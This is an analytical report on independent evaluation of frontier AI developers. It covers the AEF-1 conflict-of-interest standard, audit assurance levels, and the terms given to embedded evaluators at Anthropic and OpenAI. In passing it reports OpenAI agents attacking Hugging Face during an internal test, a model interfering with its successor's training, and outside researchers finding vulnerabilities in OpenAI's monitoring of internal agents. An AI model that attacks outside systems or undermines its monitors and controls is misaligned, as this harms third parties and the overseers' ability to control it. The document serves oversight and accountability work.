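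SecureBio states in its principles that it publishes its own report, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A developer that can withhold approval can block the whole report instead of redacting an unfavourable passage. Anthropic may never block a report. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current one.

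The two positions may be compatible in a narrow sense, since SecureBio allows exceptions and AEF-1 covers many kinds of evaluation. Even so, an organisation that helped write the standard accepted weaker control over publication than its principles suggest. The alternative may have been no review, which would have left the public with only Anthropic's account. But a minimum standard has little force if evaluators accept less whenever they consider a limited review better than none.

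### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman criticised the ties between Forum members, AI companies and their wealthy donors. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard was full of loopholes.

Bak-Coleman illustrates these conflicts with the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy, who start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. Andy also fears that he won't be invited again if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the AEF-1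 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

| Objection | What AEF-1 covers | What a specific rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future jobs | Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and job talks |
| Control by competitors | A ban on control by the developer, and disclosure of a competitor's stake | A ban on control by a competitor |
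| Family and friends | Shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant | Shares and jobs of other relatives and close associates |
| Hope of future access | Only the general duty to disclose conflicts | Later access agreed before the evaluation begins |
| Donors' investments | Only the general duty to disclose conflicts | A list of large donors and their known stakes in AI companies |

Bak-Coleman is right about the employment question, which asks only about jobs held "simultaneously" and has no look-back period. Someone could leave an AI developer on Friday, start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1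 checklist did not list the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI, contributed to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover all these cases. METR went beyond the checklist when it disclosed the job talks with Anthropic, which the specific question did not require. But the missing entry in the May checklist suggests that evaluators will not always do this without a prompt. Adding a look-back period would take little effort. Former employees could still take part, and readers would know about their past employment.

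The objection about competitors also applies to AEF-1, because section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but does not mention its rivals. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator that assessed OpenAI without breaking that clause, as long as the evaluator disclosed Anthropic's stake under section 2.4. Such an evaluator might exaggerate faults rather than overlook them, which would also reduce rigour.

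Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, a company that Anthropic invested in during April 2025 and that OpenAI named as an outside assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. The case shows how the gap could matter, but not that anyone has exploited it. American heart associations use a remedy short of exclusion when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

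Family ties are harder to define. A rule that covers a spouse's shares but not a sister's leaves out a relationship most people would want to know about. But a rule that covered every friend and former colleague would apply to nearly everyone in a field this small, and a long list of weak ties could hide a strong one. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. That test would be more useful here than a list of relatives, if someone other than the person with the tie applied it.

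Disclosure does even less to address evaluators' hope of future access. Every evaluator that wants to test the next model has this interest, so every checklist would contain the same answer, which would not help readers tell evaluators apart. The pressure would be lower if evaluators were guaranteed access to the next few models regardless of their findings, or if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. Developers would have to agree to either change, so evaluators cannot make it by rewriting their own standard.

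Donors' investments fall between these cases. An evaluator can name its large donors, but it may not know what shares they own, especially if the money passes through a foundation. It could ask them and report any refusal to answer. That would help readers more than the present rule does, but it would not show whether a donor had influenced an assessment.

Some of Bak-Coleman's other criticisms are weaker. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but AEF-1 also covers access, methods and publication, so it needs more room. He also says that about a third of its 39 references are to its writers' own work and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. That omission may explain why AEF-1 lacks a look-back period, which is routine elsewhere.

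Medical journals also have editors, who receive authors' disclosures and can ask questions or reject the paper. A longer checklist would not add this review, because evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves and can publish whatever they answered. If an evaluator leaves out a conflict of interest, someone like Bak-Coleman has to find it by comparing staff pages with old announcements.

### Four levels of assurance

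AEF-1 helps readers judge whether an evaluator was free to report what it found, but is less useful for judging whether the evaluator investigated thoroughly enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal AVERI published in January 2026, aims to show how thorough an evaluation was. It observes that leading AI developers face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains. It adds that doubt about developers' safety and security claims can discourage people from using AI where it would help.

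AVERI wants auditors to check those claims with secure access to information that the developer does not publish. At higher AALs, the auditor has more access to internal information and takes less on trust. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a fixed period. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, and it would give assurance strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

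AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, according to a summary by the security consultancy RockCyber. RockCyber rates AAL-2 as only partly feasible so far. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

The amount an audit takes on trust affects which mistakes it can catch. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI. If OpenAI had been mistaken, the review would have repeated the mistake, but a deeper audit could discover it by checking the assurances against internal records.

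Continuous auditing addresses a different weakness, which is that occasional audits can miss lapses between visits. Suppose a developer neglects an important safeguard for three months of the year, and an auditor visits for one month, starting at a random time. The visit overlaps with the lapse only about a third of the time ((3 + 1)/12). If the developer knows the date in advance, it can restore the safeguard before the auditor arrives. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that wasn't close to a scheduled outside audit, so an auditor who came only before releases would not have been there.

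An AAL describes the audit, not the developer. A company could truthfully advertise that it had undergone a thorough AAL-2 audit even if the audit found that its safeguards were terrible, so readers would need to see the findings along with the grade. An audit can also be thorough without being open to public scrutiny. For its November assessment, METR saw unusually sensitive internal data, but the public could not see most of the evidence that mattered. A high AAL might reassure readers in such a case if they trusted whoever awarded it.

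### What a visible grade could be worth

RockCyber advises businesses that buy AI products not to apply the four levels in full, since most suppliers are not frontier developers. It suggests they use the distinction behind them and ask whether the assessor had secure access to non-public information or only read the supplier's public material. A buyer can ask this without technical knowledge of AI. If enough buyers asked, a developer could recover some of the cost of a deeper audit through extra sales.

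Insurers could reward rigorous evaluation with lower premiums, but the earlier worked example suggests a limit. In that example, the developer bore $200 million of the harm from a missed flaw and saved $5.2 million by choosing the lenient evaluator. Suppose an insurer takes over the $200 million liability and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay.

| What the insurer can see | Premium after rigorous test ($m) | Premium after lenient test ($m) | Developer's saving from choosing the lenient test ($m) |
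|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between the tests | Same | Same | 15.2 |
| A grade that shows the difference | 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 200 = 14 | 5.2 |

Without a grade, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer no longer pays for the flaws a lenient test misses. With a grade, the insurer can offer a $10 million discount for the rigorous test, but this only restores the incentive the developer had before it bought insurance, and the lenient test is still cheaper. An insurer has no reason to offer a discount for harm it will never have to pay for. The discount would change the developer's choice only if the insured liability exceeded $304 million, the same threshold as before.

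A government could go further because it can consider harm to everyone. If it reserved a contract worth more than $5.2 million in profit for developers with the higher grade, the rigorous evaluator would become the cheaper choice in the example. These incentives depend on the grade tracking rigour, because a developer that could get the same grade from a lenient auditor would still receive the discount and the contract.

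### Who would check the grade?

The history of credit ratings is a reason to doubt that last assumption. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor could attract clients by awarding AAL-2 for work that deserved AAL-1, and readers may see only the label. Two honest auditors might also interpret the levels differently, just as similar grades from two rating agencies can indicate different risks.

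An AAL should at least be easier to check than a credit rating, which may take years to prove wrong. An audit's depth depends mostly on things that leave records straight away, such as which internal documents the auditor received, which systems it could enter, whom it interviewed and how many days it worked. A supervisor with access to these records could tell whether an auditor had done the work required for the level it claimed. Judging whether the auditor had used its access well would take more skill.

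Several organisations could do the supervising. An association of auditors could inspect its own members, but it would depend on their support. Insurers have money at stake and could send their own inspectors, at least for the liability they cover. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises American company audits, but Congress had to pass a law to create it. A purely voluntary scheme would need developers to let a supervisor see confidential records, and a developer with a doubtful grade would be the least willing to do so.

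### What developers and governments have written

Four months before the AI Evaluator Forum began, the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), described how its members assess their models. It said that developers' own teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards. Developers use outside assessment "where appropriate" to supplement this work, and outsiders may help at either stage.

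According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can have three purposes. A confirmatory assessment checks how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. A robustness assessment applies independent methods. Outsiders can also supply expertise that the developer lacks. A confirmatory assessment may find that a developer carried out a weak test exactly as described. Readers who see only that an outsider "confirmed" the result could wrongly assume that the outsider ran independent tests.

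The association says developers may choose when and how deeply to involve assessors based on what is most likely to produce useful results, given the model, its intended use, the assessors' qualifications and the risk. Some discretion makes sense, since a minor update doesn't need the same scrutiny as a much more capable model. But that discretion also lets a developer choose a short confirmatory assessment to fit the release date. AEF-1 does not clearly prevent this. A developer could decide when to invite an evaluator and for how long, and the evaluator could still meet the standard by controlling its own methods within those limits and disclosing them.

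Governments have concentrated on the quality of measurement. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a best-practice document to help outside evaluators. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it when they shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

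The UK's AISI says the document is the network's first such guidance and that agreement among leading institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance is needed, since many of the benchmark results in *Evaluation Cards* lacked basic settings. Common methods would also make it harder for an evaluator to hide an easy test behind unusual settings. But the guidance does not replace AEF-1, because a well-measured result can still come from an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer.

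| Document | Who wrote it | What it mainly deals with | Who decides how deep the work goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators | Independence, access and disclosure | The evaluator and developer, by agreement |
| AI Assurance Levels | AVERI | The depth of an audit | The evaluator and developer, with the level made visible |
| Frontier Model Forum report | The developers' association | How developers use outside assessors | Mainly the developer |
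| International network's guidance | Government institutes | The quality and comparability of measurement | The evaluator, within the access it has |

### When a developer can hire someone else

A developer that dislikes AEF-1 can hire an evaluator that has not adopted it, or use its own staff. The standard can influence that choice only if customers, insurers or governments treat evaluations done under AEF-1 differently from others. They have reason to do so if rigorous evaluators are more likely than lenient ones to adopt the standard.

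Suppose half of all evaluators are rigorous, and 90% of the rigorous ones adopt the standard, compared with 30% of the lenient ones. An evaluator that has adopted the standard then has a 75% chance of being rigorous, while one that has not has a 12.5% chance. A developer that hired a non-adopter would invite suspicion. But if 90% of lenient evaluators also adopted the standard, the chance would be 50% for both groups, and readers could not use adoption to judge whether an evaluator was rigorous.

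AEF-1 therefore needs conditions that poor evaluators find hard to meet. Its rules on control and conflicts should exclude some evaluators that are too close to the developer, and would do so more reliably with the changes that Bak-Coleman's criticism suggests. They would not exclude an honest evaluator with little skill and only two weeks for the work, because it can disclose its funding as easily as a good evaluator can. AVERI's levels are better suited to exposing a lack of skill or time, so the two standards would work best together.

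The shortage of evaluators makes rotation and random assignment difficult, but it may help AEF-1. If the few groups able to test for a particular danger all refused to work below the minimum, a developer would have nobody else to hire. But they would have to keep refusing under pressure, and SecureBio's agreement with Anthropic shows how hard that is when the developer controls access. Competition law might also limit how far rival evaluators can agree to turn down work. Any success would also attract new evaluators, and some might try to win business by asking developers for less.

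NPR reported that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". AEF-1 could define "independent" in such promises. The developers could also require adoption by citing in their system cards only outside evaluations that have a completed checklist. Anthropic already imposes common terms on its cyber testers, so it could do this without waiting for a law. A competitor that did not follow could still use a quicker, less demanding evaluator, and might release its model first.

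## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator that works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, and by late November they had announced arrangements with six organisations. The terms each evaluator negotiated determine what it can see and what it can tell the public.

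### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also urged developers to improve their models more slowly. He said that month that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, responded by promising "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

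Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside developers because tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm during internal use, such as the Hugging Face attack or a model's interference with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning the model.

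"Employee-like" access is a vague standard. A member of the risk team may read incident reports and training records that a salesperson never sees, so a developer could meet the standard while giving an evaluator very little access.

### Five conditions

Evaluators tried to settle such questions before the contracts were written. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, lists five conditions:

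1. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it. Payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
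4. Developers should not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding should survive such a report.
5. Evaluators should have the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

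The first condition goes further than AEF-1, the Forum's general standard, because it excludes evaluators owned by a competitor as well as those owned by the company under evaluation. The third is easier to evade, because a developer can call almost any detail of how it trains a model critical intellectual property, including details that may be evidence of danger. The fourth protects evaluators but not the developer's employees who speak to them.

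More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter by mid-October. Some worked for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which were among the organisations that would negotiate with developers that autumn. But they signed in a personal capacity, so the letter did not commit their employers to refusing worse terms.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments METR had announced the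 month before.

Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, because the pooled or government funding that it would prefer does not yet exist.

The two companies were already doing a great deal of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Forum's first condition would rule out an evaluator that does so much other business with the developer.

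Accenture's conflict comes from selling services built on the product it evaluates, whereas Arthur Andersen's came from selling consulting to the company it audited. A report that Claude was dangerous could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic didn't object. Accenture would still have a reason to find ordinary faults, since clients would blame it for them, but it would gain more from having Anthropic fix them quietly than from publishing them.

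In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including no equity in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is big enough not to depend on the developer financially, though it would still have a lot to lose.

The announcement left the most important terms open. In mid-October, Anthropic and Accenture were still working out what the evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

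### The dispute over publication

That same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, about three weeks after the promises. One of them said Anthropic had shifted its position in some talks by 8 October.

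The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They have some reason to worry, because an evaluator's staff may later work inside a competitor, and the evaluator's security may fail. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

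One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work, though staff would probably be less candid with an observer present. Another was to prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for this kind of access and could not compare two companies' practices from the inside.

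Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

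These replies leave much of the report undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but it may not need to if it can remove every confidential passage. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the developers already used with some evaluators. It could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

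On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and the limits of their access, according to a second Reuters report.

### What METR obtained at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This comes close to the Forum's fifth condition, which also compares evaluators' access with that of risk assessment staff. The letter allows companies to withhold customer data, but Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information and the architecture, or basic design, of its models.

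Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture as categories of redaction, whereas Reuters describes them as limits on access. The difference matters because METR can use redacted evidence to reach its conclusions, but not evidence it never saw.

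Public challenges from METR give Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Readers could not judge who was right, but repeated complaints would embarrass Anthropic, and a report that drew none would be more convincing.

METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research came out in November, three weeks after the announcement, but it does not show how these rules work in practice. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the promise to embed evaluators and was separate from it. Under the new rules, Anthropic might have had to leave more of the evidence in the report. But Anthropic also considers information about training and computing power too commercially sensitive to publish, and a report on research speed can hardly avoid either.

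Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier, at least until it finishes its current review. It makes sense to build trust before sharing secrets, but Anthropic, the company under review, also decides whether SecureBio moves up, which puts pressure on SecureBio to review it favorably. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion, such as secure handling of data, and by stating that the content of a review plays no part.

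### Can six people inspect a frontier developer?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six people with access at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives.

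He is probably right about the volume. Three investigators at OpenAI could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, and METR's team at Anthropic must cover a whole company. METR could not easily send more people, because it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and covering five developers at this rate would take 30 of them.

Employees can make a small team more effective by telling it where to look. Suppose a developer has 100 internal systems, one of which has a serious flaw, and the team has time to examine 15. If the team chooses at random, it has a 15% chance of examining the flawed system. If an employee who knows about the flaw has a 50% chance of pointing the team to it, the chance rises to 57.5% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15). In this hypothetical, tripling the size of the team instead would raise the chance only to 45%. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR as they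 would with colleagues who work on alignment.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to outside evaluators became more delicate at OpenAI. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

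According to the blogger thezvi, the stated grounds were some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

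The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and also be right about the company's intentions. Their complaints about access do not show what they shared or whether OpenAI had authorised it. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, especially if it is about to admit outsiders.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, whether or not they were justified. Staff who do not know exactly what they may say will tend to say much less than they are allowed to. A rule stating what they may tell an embedded evaluator, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help, but the Forum's letter does not include one.

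### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
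|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear; described as a first phase | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Approved employees; contact with others goes through OpenAI | Two reports, after redaction |
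| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Approved researchers | Findings, but not on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying models' internal workings | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |

METR's assessment covers one reinforcement learning training run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, and thezvi adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on the two organisations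 agreeing on its scope.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

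Under another rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact. But if an engineer says that a safeguard is often switched off and no record shows it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

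Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it could discover that a reassuring result came from a weak test. The follow-up would also cover how OpenAI uses results when deciding whether to release a model. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because they include the models the public knows least about.

Goodfire's work looks least like an independent evaluation. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. None of this makes the research less useful to OpenAI, and catching a problem during training may do more good than reporting it afterwards. But the public should not treat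 the agreement as equivalent to METR's.

### Do these agreements amount to employee-like access?

Many safety researchers thought the arrangements fell well short. According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the invented example above, this would make the team less likely to get a tip when it most needs one, because an employee missing from the list may know about a problem that OpenAI did not think to include in the scope.

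Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams. It reports that OpenAI can cite technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property to withhold information from Apollo, and criticises the company for giving each evaluator different terms. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this an embedded evaluator's main job.

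OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and included some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, which asks for less than Altman had promised, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi.

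The lack of an official standard is a weak excuse, because the Forum had published one two months earlier and Anthropic had given METR broader access in October. The argument for starting with pilots is better. OpenAI cannot know in advance how evaluators will handle its secrets, and a limited project that finishes may be worth more than a broad one that ends early in a dispute. Still, these terms do not meet the September promise, because an employee does not need permission to speak to most colleagues.

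### The arrangements against the Forum's conditions

The table below compares the seven arrangements with the letter. The second condition applies to a developer's whole programme, so each company has the same entry for all its arrangements.

| Arrangement | 1. Independence | 2. Range of views | 3. Openness | 4. Protection from retaliation | 5. Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Fails: large shared business | Partly: three evaluators, one with deep access | Undecided in October | Weak: Anthropic pays | Undecided in October |
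| METR at Anthropic | Mostly: no fee, but free tokens | As above | Mostly: no veto, redactions open to challenge | Partly: donors pay, but Anthropic grants access | Mostly: model architecture and legal material excluded |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Weak: needs approval to publish | As above | Weak: Anthropic can block a report | Weak: later access depends on Anthropic | Fails: narrow review |
| METR at OpenAI | Mostly: no fee, but free tokens | Partly: four evaluators, none with broad access | Partly: redactions | Partly: donors pay, but OpenAI grants access | Fails: one training run |
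| Apollo at OpenAI | Partly: also sells monitoring software | As above | Partly: can explain redactions, but not freely report conversations | Unclear | Fails: approved contacts, no Slack |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Mostly: a nonprofit | As above | Partly: nothing on internal-only models | Unclear | Fails: selected tests and models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful: works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | As above | Partly: will publish findings | Unclear | Unclear: "deep access" |

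METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. METR got much less at OpenAI, which shows that the developer's willingness matters more than the evaluator's reputation. The fourth column is the weakest overall. Even METR, which could publish a damning report without losing its income, has no known guarantee that Anthropic or OpenAI would invite it back.

### How separate negotiations can weaken terms

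Developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report, as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters. Developers gain more leverage by negotiating with each evaluator separately. Suppose two evaluators are competing for the only place a developer offers. Each values the place at 10 points with strong terms, such as the right to publish without approval, and at 6 with weak terms. The developer prefers weak terms and chooses at random if both evaluators ask for the same terms.

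| One evaluator's choice | Expected value if its rival insists on strong terms | Expected value if its rival accepts weak terms |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on strong terms | 5 | 0 |
| Accept weak terms in private | 6 | 3 |
| Accept weak terms in public | 4 | 2 |

When the terms are private, each evaluator does better by accepting weak terms, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accept them and expect 3 points each, although they would have had 5 each if both had insisted on stronger ones.

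The last row assumes that contracts are public and that an evaluator with weak terms loses credibility worth 2 points. An evaluator then does better to insist if it expects its rival to insist (5 against 4), but still does better to give way if it expects its rival to give way (2 against 0). Publishing the terms therefore helps only if evaluators trust one another to insist. A joint statement like the Forum's letter can create that trust, and would do so more reliably if organisations had signed it, not just individuals.

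Developers could also promise every evaluator the best terms they give any other, as countries do with tariffs in some trade treaties. SecureBio would then have the same publication rights at Anthropic as METR. But a developer might refuse METR generous terms if it had to offer them to every new evaluator.

Evaluators' bargaining power also depends on whether the developer needs them. If it can simply take no evaluators, they gain nothing by insisting on their terms. Amodei's and Altman's public promises helped by making it hard for either company to turn all evaluators away.

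No evidence has emerged that either company picked an evaluator because that evaluator asked for less. Anthropic gave its best terms to METR a day after METR had published its demands, and OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities rather than making close rivals compete. Apollo made the clearest concession when it accepted a list of approved contacts in November, after calling employee-equivalent access necessary for meaningful testing in September. Apollo may have preferred limited access to none, as SecureBio seems to have done, and a developer can obtain that concession even if no other evaluator is competing for the work.

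### Terms have risen, but not to the level promised

Control over publication is the easiest term to follow over time, because evaluators now often disclose it.

| Work | Published or announced | The developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | August 2026 | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
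| METR inside Anthropic | October 2026 | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge; no veto |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | November 2026, on older terms | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

In June, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Five months later, OpenAI agreed not to remove findings from Apollo's reports just because it disliked them. Outside evaluators can also examine more than before. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Apollo can now examine training records and how models behave when OpenAI's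 own staff use them.

Terms therefore improved during 2026 for the evaluators with the best-known arrangements, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. They still fell short of what both chief executives had promised in September, by much more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It is hard to say how much the Forum's letter contributed, because the companies were also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack, a White House agreement and public criticism. If that pressure fades, the terms could worsen again, because the developers set them by contract and can offer less next time.

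No report from the new embedded arrangements appears to have been published by early December 2026. METR published three related pieces from other work in October and November. Two reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. For the third, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI let them publish that result, so outsiders could sometimes report unwelcome findings without being embedded.

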